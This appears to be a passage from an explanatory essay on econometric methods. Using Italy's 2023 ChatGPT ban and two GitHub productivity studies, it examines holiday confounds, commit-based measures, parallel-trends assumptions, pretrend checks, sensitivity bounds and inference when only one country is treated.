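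A French holiday may have helped to produce that peak. Thursday 18 May was Ascension Day, a public holiday in France but not in Italy or Portugal, and many people in France also take the Friday off. French accounts made up about four fifths of the control group before matching. Bonabi and colleagues' control for working days covers the Thursday but not the Friday, so a long French weekend could have made Italians look unusually active. Productivity showed no such peak that week, with an IRR of 1.006, so the holiday can help explain the peak only if it interrupted reviewing more than coding. It may have, since reviewers need colleagues who are at work.

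New repositories followed the same puzzling pattern. They did not fall during the ban, but afterwards they were 9.9% above their old level. Both measures barely reacted to the loss of ChatGPT yet rose by about a tenth when it returned, which suggests that something else changed among Italian accounts in May. For instance, university projects due before the summer exams could explain the rise if Italian students use GitHub for them more than French students do.

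The clearest sign that losing the chatbot reduced knowledge sharing comes from the ban's first week. When Bonabi and colleagues included only that week of the ban, they found a 12% drop, significant at the 10% level. In the weekly estimates, the drop was gone by the second week.

### Did the earlier study stop too soon?

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement about output to the different lengths of the two studies. They argue that software development goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, so four days are too few to show the effect of losing a tool. If they are right, the drop in output should start small and grow.

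Their own estimates show the opposite. The largest of the four weekly drops, 7.9%, came in the first week of the ban, and by the third week the drop was only 0.7%. When they used the first week alone, because fewer people would have found a way around the block by then, they got a drop of 8.7%. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at nearly the same days and found no fall. Their four days during the ban are all in that first week, 1 to 7 April, and their four "before" days are all in the week before the ban, which is the baseline for the 7.9%.

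The earlier study omits only three days of that first ban week, the opening weekend and Good Friday. If the ban had no effect from Monday to Thursday and every day contributed equally to the week's output, output on those three days would have to fall by 18% to produce a 7.9% drop for the week. The fall would have to be even larger because people write less code at weekends. Kreitmeir and Raschky excluded Good Friday as a holiday in all four countries, but it is an ordinary working day in Italy and most of France, so it might deserve a closer look. However, one Friday is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

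The choice of control countries is another possible explanation. Kreitmeir and Raschky's four days fell in the week before Easter, and the Thursday was a public holiday in most of Spain. Low Spanish output would make Italian output look better by comparison and could hide a drop. However, they repeated the analysis leaving out each control country in turn, and their results held without Spain. They did not try Portugal as a control, which only the later study did.

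Removing the time trends does not bring the studies' estimates closer together. Bonabi and colleagues did not use separate trends for Italy and the control countries, and when Kreitmeir and Raschky left theirs out, their estimate moved further from a drop.

The remaining difference is how each team turned commits into a number. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a yes-or-no measure, while Bonabi and colleagues used a weekly count. This difference is bigger than the one in which activities they included as output, because commits dominate both measures. In the 2024 data, about 96% of the account-days with any output included a commit.

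Kreitmeir and Raschky also tested counts and again found no significant change (estimate +0.012, standard error 0.0145). But they took the logarithm of one plus the count, which gives heavy users much less influence than a Poisson regression does. In the earlier example of eleven Italians, where only the heaviest user cuts back, the estimated drop is about 2% with the logarithm and 17% with the Poisson regression. A fall concentrated among very active accounts could therefore appear in the Poisson study but not in Kreitmeir and Raschky's.

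Another difference is that the 2025 dataset probably leaves out weeks in which an account did nothing. A complete record of 21,151 Italian accounts over 16 weeks would have 338,416 rows, but Bonabi and colleagues report 133,400. If most of the missing rows are inactive weeks, their 6.4% describes how much people produced in the weeks when they were active, and would not reflect anyone who stopped working altogether. Both results could then be correct, since as many Italians as usual could have been working but making fewer commits.

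This is still a guess. Anyone could test it by running both regressions on the same accounts for the same days, using GitHub's public log. Bonabi and colleagues' paper, last revised on 1 July 2025, does not include that comparison. Until someone makes it, the 6.4% drop should count as a plausible estimate from one way of analysing the data. The two teams also disagree about whether beginners produced more or less during the ban, and the length of the study cannot explain that either.

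### What does a commit measure?

Even if researchers agreed on how many commits Italy lost, they would still need to know whether fewer commits meant less useful work. A master's thesis by Franzen (2024), for example, interprets a rise in activity as a sign that coding became less efficient. It compares Italy with Germany, using 10,520 GitHub users and four weeks of data around the start of the ban, and finds that GitHub activity rose by 12% among users affiliated with an organisation.

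That interpretation is reasonable. With a chatbot, a programmer might fix a bug on the first attempt and make one commit. Without it, the same fix might take five attempts and five commits. The programmer would look more productive to anyone counting commits, even though the work took longer and the resulting program was the same. But by the same reasoning, a fall in activity can mean higher efficiency, so an evaluator cannot tell from the count alone whether efficiency rose or fell.

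Newer evidence shows that coding activity can grow much faster than the output of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI tools. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. Adding coding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of apps did not grow.

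Commits rose to 2.8 times their old level but releases rose to only 1.3 times, so each release now takes more than twice as many commits. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human steps in making software. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and approve it, and faster coding does little to speed up that work. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other.

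These proportions may not apply to Italy in 2023. ChatGPT users then had to copy code into their projects by hand, so they probably read more of it than people read of an agent's work today, and a lost commit may have mattered more. As a rough illustration, releases in the 2026 data changed about a quarter as much as commits on a logarithmic scale. If the same ratio had held in Italy, a 6.4% drop in activity would have meant about 1.7% fewer releases.

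A change that small would have been undetectable. In the 2023 paper, the standard error for releases was about a fifth of the average, so only a drop of roughly 40% or more would have been significant. Commits are common enough to measure precisely, but they are a poor measure of what users of the software gained or lost. Releases are a better one, but there are too few of them over a few days, so an evaluator who wants to use them needs a longer ban or many more accounts.

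Neither study's measure of output includes work in private repositories. Before the ban, the matched Italian accounts averaged 3.96 contributions a week to private repositories and 3.44 commits a week to public ones. Much of the private work is probably for employers. If losing ChatGPT slowed people down at their jobs, they may have caught up by spending less time on public side projects. Public commits would then fall even if employers noticed no change. It is just as possible that the ban harmed private work more than public work, for instance because many companies prohibit the tools that get around a block.

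It is also uncertain how many hours programmers worked. Fewer commits would suggest lower productivity if hours stayed the same, but people might have just taken time off. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated working hours by the time between an account's first and last action of the day, which changed by about two minutes, not a significant difference. This measure is crude because someone who works all day and uploads everything at once at the end appears to have worked no time.

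## Would the countries have moved together without the ban?

The 6.4% drop that Bonabi and colleagues report is the ban's effect only if Italian output would otherwise have changed by the same percentage as French and Portuguese output. This is the parallel-trends assumption. For counts, with France as the control, it reads

E[Y₂(0) | Italy] − E[Y₁(0) | Italy] = E[Y₂(0) | France] − E[Y₁(0) | France]

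where Y(0) is output without a ban, and periods 1 and 2 are the weeks before and during it. Researchers can measure three of these four averages. The other one, Italian output in April 2023 with ChatGPT still available, never existed. More accounts or better software would not reveal it, so all the evidence for the assumption is indirect.

### Similar countries can still drift apart

Bonabi and colleagues argue that France and Portugal are suitable comparisons because they resemble Italy. The three countries have similar incomes per person, and software makes up between 0.4% and 1% of each economy. All three belong to the European Union and follow the same data protection law, and English is not a main language in any of them.

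These facts hardly changed between February and May 2023, so they are weak evidence about how output would have changed in those months. If Italians always write 10% more code than the French, the user constants remove that gap. Short-term differences between countries, such as holidays, university exams or a strike, can still bias the comparison, even if the countries have identical incomes and laws. Similarity does offer some protection against shared shocks, because a slump in the European software market would probably affect similar countries about equally.

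### Parallel in counts, but not in percentages

The choice between counts and percentages can create an effect where there is none. Suppose that output would have changed like this without a ban:

| Commits per person | Before | During | Change in commits | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 | 12 | +2 | +20% |
| France | 20 | 22 | +2 | +10% |

If the ban did nothing, a researcher who compares counts would correctly find no effect, but one who compares percentages would expect Italians to reach only 11 commits and conclude that the ban raised their output by 9%.

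*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows when researchers can ignore this problem. Parallel trends holds for every rescaling that keeps people in the same order, such as taking logarithms, only if the whole distribution of output moves in parallel. For any number of commits, the share of people with at most that many must change by the same number of percentage points in both countries. This requires each population to consist of two parts, one that is as good as randomly divided between the countries and one whose distribution of output stays the same over time. Nobody assigned programmers to Italy or France at random, and their output changes around holidays. Roth and colleagues expect most difference-in-differences studies to fail this condition.

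The condition can be tested. Suppose the share of French programmers with more than 50 commits fell from 10% to 4%, and 5% of Italians started above 50. A parallel drop of 6 percentage points would leave −1% of Italians above 50, which is impossible. Roth and Sant'Anna found this kind of contradiction in American wage data. When they compared 2007 with 2015, the assumption implied a negative number of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour in states that had raised their minimum wage. The contradiction largely disappeared when they started from 2010.

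A yes-or-no outcome like the one Kreitmeir and Raschky use avoids the difficulty, because its average describes its whole distribution. But the share of active accounts can follow parallel trends even if the number of commits does not, so an argument for the assumption in one study does not justify it in the other.

The choice between counts and percentages probably matters little for Bonabi and colleagues, because their matched groups started close together, at 3.44 commits a week in Italy and 3.17 elsewhere. If output in the control countries rose by 10%, Italy's expected output without the ban would be 3.76 commits a week using counts and 3.78 using percentages, a difference of less than 1%.

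### What can earlier weeks show?

Researchers usually check whether trends differed before the ban. If Italy and its neighbours moved together in February and March, they might have continued to do so in April without the ban. In the event study by Bonabi and colleagues, none of the seven earlier productivity estimates differs significantly from the last week before the ban, which they take as support for parallel trends.

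An estimate can be insignificant because the countries did not drift apart or because the data are too noisy to detect it. The 95% margins of error for the earlier weeks are about ±7 to ±9 percentage points, while the average drop during the ban weeks is 4.7%, so the check could easily miss a difference as large as the effect itself.

*Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) showed that this problem is common. Roth found 70 papers with event-study charts in three leading economics journals and could use 12 of them for simulations. For each, he calculated how steep a steady drift would have to be for the usual check to catch it half the time. In the worst case, a drift that steep produced a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

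He explains why with an example in which a study has one estimate from before a policy and one from after it, both equally precise, and the policy has no effect. A steady drift pushes the two estimates away from zero by the same amount in opposite directions. If the check has a 50% chance of flagging the earlier estimate, the later one also has a 50% chance of looking like a significant effect. Without the drift, that chance would be 5%.

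Passing the check can even make the bias worse. Suppose Italian output is drifting downwards. The study is more likely to pass if output happened to be unusually high in the reference week, because this hides the decline from earlier weeks. But a high reference week also makes output during the ban look lower by comparison, so the estimated drop includes both the drift and the chance error in the reference week. In Roth's simulations, when the check had a 50% chance of catching the drift, considering only studies that passed increased the bias in the average effect by as much as 48%. It could double the bias in the first period after the policy.

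Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, reply that the check is still usually worthwhile. Imagine 100 possible studies, half of them with a drift. A check that catches half of the drifting studies and raises no false alarms leaves 25 drifting studies and 50 sound ones, so the drifting share falls from a half to a third. The average bias falls too, unless the drifting studies that pass are, on average, more than 1.5 times as biased as drifting studies overall. In their simulations based on American divorce laws, checking reduced the bias of ordinary event-study estimates. But a check designed to reject 5% of sound studies rejected 15% of them, and 43% if the researcher did not correct for testing many coefficients at once.

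This defence depends on averaging over many studies. An evaluator with data from only one ban needs to know how large a drift could have gone undetected in that dataset.

### A steady decline could explain the whole drop

The productivity estimates for the eight weeks before Italy's ban mostly decline: 1.060, 1.066, 1.013, 1.030, 0.994, 0.986, 0.992 and 1 (the reference week). A straight line fitted to these numbers, with each week weighted equally, falls by 1.1 points a week (a point is 0.01 on this scale). This calculation is not in Bonabi and colleagues' paper. Extending the line into the four ban weeks gives an average of 0.953. The actual estimates for those weeks, 0.921, 0.971, 0.993 and 0.926, also average 0.953. Judging only by the earlier weeks, Italian productivity during the ban was, on average, where a steady decline would have taken it.

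The usual check would miss a decline this steep about four times in ten, even though the decline is large enough to create the entire 6.4% drop. The estimate for the earliest week would average about 1.075, but it would have to exceed about 1.092 to be significant. If the errors follow a normal distribution and any two of the seven estimates have a correlation of 0.5 because they share a reference week, the chance that at least one is significant is about 60%.

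The weeks after the ban are the best evidence against a continuing decline. If the decline had continued, those four weeks would have averaged 0.910, but they averaged 1.008, about ten points higher. A steady drift would not reverse just when ChatGPT returned. The start of the ban also looks more like a break than a drift, because the fall that week was 7.9 points and the largest weekly change before the ban was 5.3 points. Roth (2024) notes that researchers find an event study more convincing when it shows such a jump or kink close to the treatment date, because a straight line cannot explain it.

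The decline had also stopped before the ban. The first four weeks averaged 1.042 and the last four 0.993, with almost no movement within the last four. The estimated effect therefore depends heavily on how a researcher predicts the ban weeks:

| Basis for the prediction | Predicted average | Implied effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight earlier weeks | 1.018 | −6.4% |
| Line through the eight earlier weeks | 0.953 | 0.0% |
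| Line through the last four earlier weeks | 1.003 | −5.0% |
| Line through all 12 weeks without a ban | 1.009 | −5.6% |

The last row uses the weeks before and after the ban, so it interpolates between observed weeks instead of extrapolating beyond them. This is an advantage of studying a ban that ends. The estimate assumes that the ban had no after-effects and that nothing else raised Italian output in May. These calculations ignore sampling error, but they make a zero effect look less likely than a drop of about 5%.

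Productivity is the easiest of the three outcomes to assess this way. Before the ban, the weekly estimates for new programming languages range from 0.877 to 1.164, with one jump of 26 points between consecutive weeks. None of these estimates is significant. The estimates for the four ban weeks range from 0.876 to 0.965, so on this chart they look much like the lower estimates from before the ban.

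### What can eight days reveal about a trend?

Adding separate trends for Italy and the control countries lowers Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimate of the ban's effect on overall output from a statistically significant 1.16 percentage points to an insignificant 0.62.

The difference of 0.54 points implies a fitted trend of about 0.11 points per working day, because the middle of the four ban days comes five working days after the middle of the four earlier days. At that rate, Italy would gain about 7 points on its neighbours over three months, when only 23% of accounts are active on a given day to begin with. A lasting drift of that size is hard to believe.

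The fitted trend is more likely to reflect something particular to those eight days. One possible cause is the Spanish holiday on the Thursday before Easter, the last day in the data. If Spanish output fell that day, Italian output would seem to rise by comparison, and the regression could fit this as an Italian trend. The holiday cannot be the full explanation, because Kreitmeir and Raschky's results hold without Spain, but one unusual day can change a slope estimated from two four-day stretches.

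Leaving out the trend is also risky, because any difference in how work slows before Easter in each country then counts as an effect of the ban. An evaluator should report the results with and without the trend, because the data cover too short a period to determine which is right. A longer period before the ban would help more than extra accounts would.

As written, Kreitmeir and Raschky's event-study equation gives Italy both a linear trend and a separate coefficient for each day except the reference day. No regression can estimate both, because the daily coefficients can already reproduce any straight line. Abadie and colleagues warn that researchers may overlook this and report numbers that the data do not determine. Kreitmeir and Raschky may have left the trend out of their event-study charts, since the notes don't list one. If so, their check for differences before the ban uses a different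 regression from the one behind their main estimates.

### The week before Easter

Kreitmeir and Raschky exclude Good Friday as a holiday in all four of their countries, but it is a national holiday only in Spain. France observes it only in Alsace and part of Lorraine, and it has not been a public holiday in Austria since 2019. Excluding the day loses some data but should not bias the comparison of the remaining days.

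School holidays could bias the comparison between countries. Austrian schools were closed from Monday to Thursday of that week, as were schools in much of Spain. Most Italian schools closed only on the Thursday, and French schools stayed open. Parents in Austria and Spain therefore had more reason to take time off than parents in Italy. This would make Italian output look relatively high and could hide a drop caused by the ban.

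The same week in 2022 can be used for a rough correction, because it had an Easter but no ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran their regression, with the separate trends, on the four working days before Good Friday 2022 and the same days a week earlier. They use this as a placebo test and stress that the result, +1.09 points, is insignificant, but it is larger than the +0.62 they find for 2023. Subtracting the 2022 estimate from the 2023 estimate gives −0.47 points, or a 2% fall in the share of active accounts. If the errors in the two years are independent, the 95% interval runs from a 13% fall to a 9% rise. After the correction, there is no reason to think that the ban made Italians as a whole more active, though a drop is not established either.

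Bonabi and colleagues' control for official working days is useful because the three countries had different public holidays during the ban:

| Ban week | Public holidays in Italy | In France | In Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 April | None | None in most of the country | Good Friday |
| 8 to 14 April | Easter Monday | Easter Monday | None |
| 15 to 21 April | None | None | None |
| 22 to 28 April | 25 April | None | 25 April |

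The control does not cover school holidays, which are long in France and staggered across three zones, A, B and C. In 2023 the winter holidays ran from 4 February to 5 March, almost exactly the four weeks in which Italian productivity looked high. The spring holidays began on 8 April, in the second week of the ban, and followed the same order. If French parents write less code when schools are closed, the apparent Italian decline before the ban was really French programmers returning to work. A fairer comparison would then pair weeks in which the same zones were on holiday:

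| Zones on holiday | Winter week | Productivity | Spring week | Productivity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 10 February | 1.060 | 8 to 14 April | 0.971 | −8.4% |
| A and B | 11 to 17 February | 1.066 | 15 to 21 April | 0.993 | −6.8% |
| B and C | 18 to 24 February | 1.013 | 22 to 28 April | 0.926 | −8.6% |
| C | 25 February to 3 March | 1.030 | 29 April to 5 May | 0.987 | −4.2% |

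The first three pairs compare ban weeks with ordinary weeks, and the last compares the week after the ban with an ordinary week. The remaining ban week, 1 to 7 April, had no French school holidays and was 7.3% below the March average. On this reading, the ban's effect was a fairly steady 7% to 9%, and about half of it disappeared in the first week after access returned.

There are reasons to doubt this. Paris, where many French programmers work, is in zone C, so Italian output should have looked highest when that zone was on holiday, but it looked higher in the two weeks before. Each weekly estimate also has a standard error of about 4 points, so the four pairs could easily match by coincidence. And most Italian schools closed on Thursday 6 April, two days before the first French ones, which might account for part of the large drop in the ban's first week. Many GitHub profiles name a city,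 so researchers could test the idea properly by comparing French accounts in zones on holiday with French accounts elsewhere. They could then adjust the control group for the difference.

### Building a better comparison group

Bonabi and colleagues use matching, which helps when the two groups contain different kinds of people. If beginners' output grows faster and Italy has more beginners, comparing Italian beginners with foreign beginners removes that source of divergence. But matching cannot remove national shocks such as public holidays, which fall on different days in France and Italy however similar the matched programmers are.

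Matching on past output can also bias the comparison. The Italians averaged fewer pull requests than the controls, so the matching favours foreign accounts that made few in February and March. Some of those people were less active than usual and would have returned to normal in April, which would make Italian output look low by comparison. But this effect should have lasted into May, and the drop in productivity did not, so it is unlikely to be the main explanation for the drop.

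Synthetic control works on whole countries. The researcher gives each control country a weight, with no negative weights and a total of 1, so that the weighted average follows Italy's path before the ban as closely as possible. The same weighted average then serves as Italy's counterfactual. In this invented example, one quarter France and three quarters Portugal fits perfectly:

| Commits per person | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Ban week |
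|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 11 | 12 | 11 | 10.5 |
| France | 8 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Portugal | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| ¼ France + ¾ Portugal | 11 | 12 | 11 | 11.5 |

The estimated effect is 10.5 − 11.5 = −1 commit. An ordinary difference-in-differences estimate that weighted France and Portugal equally would be −1.2, because it gives too much weight to France, whose output swings more than Italy's.

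Abadie and colleagues suggest synthetic control when countries drift apart along a curve, which a straight-line trend cannot correct. But the method needs enough comparison countries and a long enough history before the ban. If France and Portugal are the only comparison countries, the researcher has a single weight to adjust and may find no good fit. With twenty countries but only eight weeks of data, the weights may fit random noise that will not repeat in April. Kreitmeir and Raschky use a version of synthetic control for internet searches, where they have data on most of the European Union, but not for their GitHub results.

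Synthetic difference-in-differences, which Dmitry Arkhangelsky and colleagues published in 2021, combines the two approaches. It weights the control countries so that their average moves in parallel with Italy's before the ban, even if at a different level. It then gives more weight to the earlier weeks when productivity in the control countries was most like it was during the ban, and computes a difference-in-differences estimate with both sets of weights. For Italy, the week weights could matter more than the country weights, because the drop in productivity is 6.4% when measured against the average of all eight earlier weeks but only 4.1% against the average of the last four.

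Both methods assume that whatever made the weighted countries move like Italy before the ban would have continued to do so without the ban. Another shock specific to Italy that began on 1 April would bias their estimates, just as it would bias the simpler comparison.

### How wrong could the assumption be?

A researcher can also accept that parallel trends is probably false and ask how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published a method for this in 2023. It limits how far the countries could have drifted apart without the ban, based on how far they drifted apart before it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) describes setting this limit at a multiple, M, of the most they drifted apart between two consecutive periods before the ban. If M is 1, the countries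 could have drifted apart in each week of the ban by as much as they did in the worst week before it.

The largest weekly change in productivity before the ban was a fall of 5.3 points, from 1.066 to 1.013. In the first ban week, productivity was 7.9 points below the reference week. With M = 1, other causes could account for up to 5.3 points in either direction, so the ban's effect lies between −13.2 and −2.6 points. The whole range stays below zero unless M is above about 1.5.

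The average over all four weeks is much less secure because the drift can accumulate. The drift could reach 4 × 5.3 = 21.2 points by the fourth week and average 13.3 points over the four weeks. The estimated average drop of 4.7 points then becomes a range from an 18-point drop to an 8.5-point rise. The range excludes zero only if M is below about 0.36.

Basing the limit on the worst week may be too strict. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) allows researchers to use the average of the earlier differences instead, or to give some of them more weight. The average weekly change before the ban was 1.9 points. Using that average with M = 1, the first-week effect lies between −9.8 and −6.0 points, and the upper end of the range for the four-week average is almost exactly zero.

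Another version of the method uses M to limit how much the drift's slope can change from one week to the next. If M is 0, the earlier drift must continue in a straight line, as *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains. For Italy, this gives the line calculated above and an effect of zero. If the slope can instead change by up to half a point each week, the drift could depart from the line by up to 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 5 points in the four ban weeks. The average is 2.5, so the effect would lie between −2.5 and +2.5 points. This version suits slow changes such as the spread of a new tool, but short disturbances such as holidays matter more here, and a limit based on past weekly jumps suits those.

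These ranges treat the published estimates as exact. Rambachan and Roth's full method gives a wider range because it also allows for sampling error, both in the ban weeks and in the earlier differences that set the limit. With sampling error included, the first-week drop of 7.9 points could be as small as 1.6 even if parallel trends held perfectly, so a fairly small drift would make zero plausible. But part of the 5.3-point change that sets the limit is probably noise too, in which case the true differences between the countries were smaller.

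Researchers have to choose M themselves, because no formula gives it. Roth urges them to use what they know about the setting, which for a ban means listing the holidays, strikes and deadlines on both sides of the border before looking at the results. A ban that began in an ordinary week of October would justify a smaller M than one that began a week before Easter.

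## How certain can a result be when only one country is banned?

Bonabi and colleagues report a 6.4% drop with a standard error of 2.1 points. The estimate looks precise because they followed tens of thousands of accounts. But all the Italian accounts were exposed to the same events that April, so following thousands more would not give researchers a second case for comparison.

### More users do not mean more countries

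Write ΔYᵢ for the change in a programmer's weekly output from before the ban to during it:

ΔYᵢ = γ + βDᵢ + sⱼ + uᵢ

Here γ is the change common to all countries, β is the effect of the ban, and Dᵢ is 1 for Italians and 0 for everyone else. The term sⱼ is a shock shared by everyone in country j, such as a strike, and uᵢ is anything specific to one person, such as a new job or a bad cold.

The difference-in-differences estimate equals β plus two errors. One is Italy's shock minus the average shock in the control countries. The other is the average personal error among Italians minus the average among the controls. Suppose a study has n programmers in Italy and another n spread evenly over m control countries, and all the errors are independent. The variance of the estimate is then

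σₛ²(1 + 1/m) + 2σᵤ²/n

where σₛ and σᵤ are the standard deviations of the country shocks and the personal errors. Only the second term contains n. Adding control countries shrinks the first term, but never below σₛ², because Italy's own shock remains.

In this invented example, personal errors have a standard deviation of 10 commits, country shocks have one of 0.3, and there are two control countries:

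| Programmers on each side | Error from users | Error from countries | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.37 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With 10,000 programmers in each group, a researcher who counted only the error from users would report a standard error of 0.14, but the true standard error is almost three times as large.

Both GitHub studies cluster their standard errors by user. This allows one person's errors to be correlated over time, as they might be when an illness lasts several days. But it assumes that different people's errors are independent, which means setting σₛ to zero. Even without national shocks, that assumption is doubtful for people who work together. A pull request often needs a second person to merge it, so one absent project owner can hold up several contributors.

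### Clustering by country does not fix it

In 2004 Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that standard errors can be far too small when shocks are shared and long-lasting. They made up laws for randomly chosen American states and estimated the laws' "effects" on women's wages. A test that should have detected an effect 5% of the time detected one up to 45% of the time. A state's wages tend to stay high or low for years, so each extra year of data adds less information than the usual formula assumes. Clustering the standard errors by state removed most of the problem, because there were fifty states and the imaginary laws applied to many of them.

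Clustered standard errors fail when only one country has a ban. The formula estimates uncertainty from how far each country's change lies from its group's average. Italy is the only country in its group, so that distance is always zero, and the formula leaves out any shock specific to Italy. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a study with one treated unit, 100 controls and no effect. The true variance was about 99 times the estimated variance, and a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 84% of the time. With five treated units, the rate was still 15%. They advise against reporting clustered standard errors when only one cluster is treated.

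Clustering by city or region doesn't help much either. It allows for a flood in Bologna, but a national shock affects every Italian city.

### How large would Italy's shocks have to be?

Bonabi and colleagues found a drop of 6.6 points on the logarithmic scale of a Poisson regression, with a standard error of 2.2. If country shocks added an independent error of about 2.5 points, the total standard error would be 3.4 and the drop would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

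The eight weekly estimates from before the ban give a rough idea of how large these shocks are, although Bonabi and colleagues do not use them this way. The estimates have a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Based on the published standard errors, personal errors alone would produce about 2.9 if they are independent from week to week. The gap between Italy and its neighbours therefore varied hardly more than it would have without country shocks, which is reassuring for the study.

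However, eight weeks are too few to be sure. A 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.1 to 6.4 points. At the upper end, weekly country shocks would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. They would add 3.5 points of error to the estimate after averaging over four ban weeks and eight earlier ones, which is more than enough to make the drop insignificant. They would add even more if a shock lasted several weeks, because averaging would remove less of it.

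### What moved when there was no ban?

A placebo test measures country shocks more directly. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran their regression as if the ban had begun a week earlier, comparing 27 to 30 March 2023 with 20 to 23 March. Most of the estimates from this test and from their Easter 2022 placebo are close to zero, but one outcome, the share of pull requests merged, moved noticeably. The table shows the results for that outcome, with standard errors in brackets.

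| Accounts | One week early, 2023 | Actual ban | Easter 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.0070 (0.0029) | +0.0045 (0.0030) | +0.0034 (0.0049) |
| Less experienced | −0.0061 (0.0033) | +0.0118 (0.0035) | +0.0054 (0.0061) |
| More experienced | −0.0076 (0.0049) | −0.0034 (0.0052) | +0.0023 (0.0071) |

For all accounts together, the share moved more in a week with no ban than it did when the ban began, and the placebo estimate is significant at the 5% level. (The share averages only 0.036 because days on which an account closed no pull request evidently count as zero. It can therefore rise because people merge more pull requests, even if the quality of the code stays the same.)

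For less experienced accounts, the estimate for the ban is 0.0118, about twice the size of the placebo estimate and opposite in sign. Both estimates use the same four days, as "after" in the placebo test and as "before" in the main analysis. If Italian merges dipped on those days for an unrelated reason and then recovered, the regression would show a fall at the placebo date and an equal rise at the start of the ban. A dip of 0.0061, the size of the placebo estimate, would account for about half of the estimate for the ban.

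Kreitmeir and Raschky describe the placebo effects as small and overwhelmingly insignificant, and their tables as a whole support that description. Each table reports 40 estimates, one for each of ten outcomes in four groups of accounts.

| Significant estimates out of 40 | Expected by chance | One week early, 2023 | Actual ban | Easter 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the 10% level | 4 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
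| At the 5% level | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Chance alone does not seem to explain what changed in Italy in the first week of April 2023. But the 40 estimates overlap heavily, so the 11 significant results may reflect only two or three separate changes. The number of significant results also doesn't show whether the ban or another Italian shock that week caused them.

The Easter placebo is less reassuring for less experienced accounts' output. Their daily chance of any output rose by 1.59 percentage points in 2022, when there was no ban, and by 1.93 points in 2023. The 2022 estimate is imprecise (standard error 1.74), partly because it covers only 7,300 such accounts, so it is weak evidence of a regular Easter pattern. But it does not rule out a pattern large enough to explain most of the 2023 rise.

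Two placebo periods are far too few to measure how much GitHub activity in Italy usually fluctuates. GitHub's public log goes back more than a decade, so a researcher could repeat the regression for hundreds of pairs of ordinary weeks and see how often they produce an estimate as large as the estimate for the ban.

### Reassigning the ban to other countries

A researcher can also pretend that each of the other countries imposed the ban. Suppose output changed by −6% in Italy, +1% in France and −1% in Portugal. Comparing each country with the average of the other two gives estimates of −6 percentage points for Italy, +4.5 for France and +1.5 for Portugal. If the ban had no effect and the three countries are equally prone to shocks, Italy had a one in three chance of having the largest estimate in absolute value, so the p-value is 1/3.

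A permutation test ranks Italy's change in output against the changes in countries without a ban, so its p-value cannot be lower than one divided by the number of countries. With three countries, as in the study by Bonabi and colleagues, the p-value would be 1/3 even if Italian output had fallen by 60%, so the test cannot give a significant result. With the four countries that Kreitmeir and Raschky used, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4. With 25 countries it is 0.04, so an evaluator who wants to use this test at the 5% level needs data from most of the European Union.

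Adding control countries helps only if their shocks resemble Italy's. A small country such as Malta has few programmers, so its average output varies more. Including many small countries makes a real effect in Italy harder to detect. If Malta had imposed the ban instead, the test would produce too many false positives. As Alvarez and colleagues explain, researchers can use the control countries to estimate how variability depends on size and rescale the estimates accordingly, but this requires many controls.

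Economists have proposed other tests that rely on stronger assumptions. In 2007 Stephen Donald and Kevin Lang worked out the exact distribution of the test statistic for a small number of groups, assuming that country shocks are normally distributed and equally volatile everywhere. In 2011 Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber dropped the assumption of normality, but their method needs many control countries, because it uses the unexplained changes in those countries to estimate how large a shock Italy might have had. They assume that shocks are independent across countries and have the same distribution in Italy as elsewhere. Even with unlimited controls, the estimate would combine the effect of the ban with Italy's own shock, so it would be right on average across the shocks Italy might have had but might not be close to the true effect in this case.

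The next table shows the effect of assuming equal volatility and normality. The last column gives how far Italy's change must be from the control average to be significant at the 5% level, measured in standard deviations of the controls' changes.

| Control countries | Smallest p-value from reassigning the ban | Multiple needed with normal, equally volatile shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 15.6 |
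| 3 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 2.1 |

If France and Portugal are the only controls and are weighted equally, a 6.4% drop in output would be significant only if the changes in French and Portuguese output were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Bonabi and colleagues pool the two countries in their main results, so readers cannot check this.

Newer methods allow Italy to be more volatile than its neighbours, as long as the researcher states a limit. Hagemann's *Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) introduced a test of this kind for a small number of large clusters. It can need many controls, however. If Italy may be up to twice as volatile as all but one of the others, a two-sided test at the 5% level takes at least 14 of them, according to Lau and Li (2025), in *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*. Their own test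 works with as few as two. Its critical value often has a simple form:

√(ρ² + 1/m) × t

where ρ is the limit on Italy's volatility relative to each control country, and t is the usual critical value with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With six controls, raising ρ from 1 to 2 raises the multiple in the table from 2.8 to 5.2.

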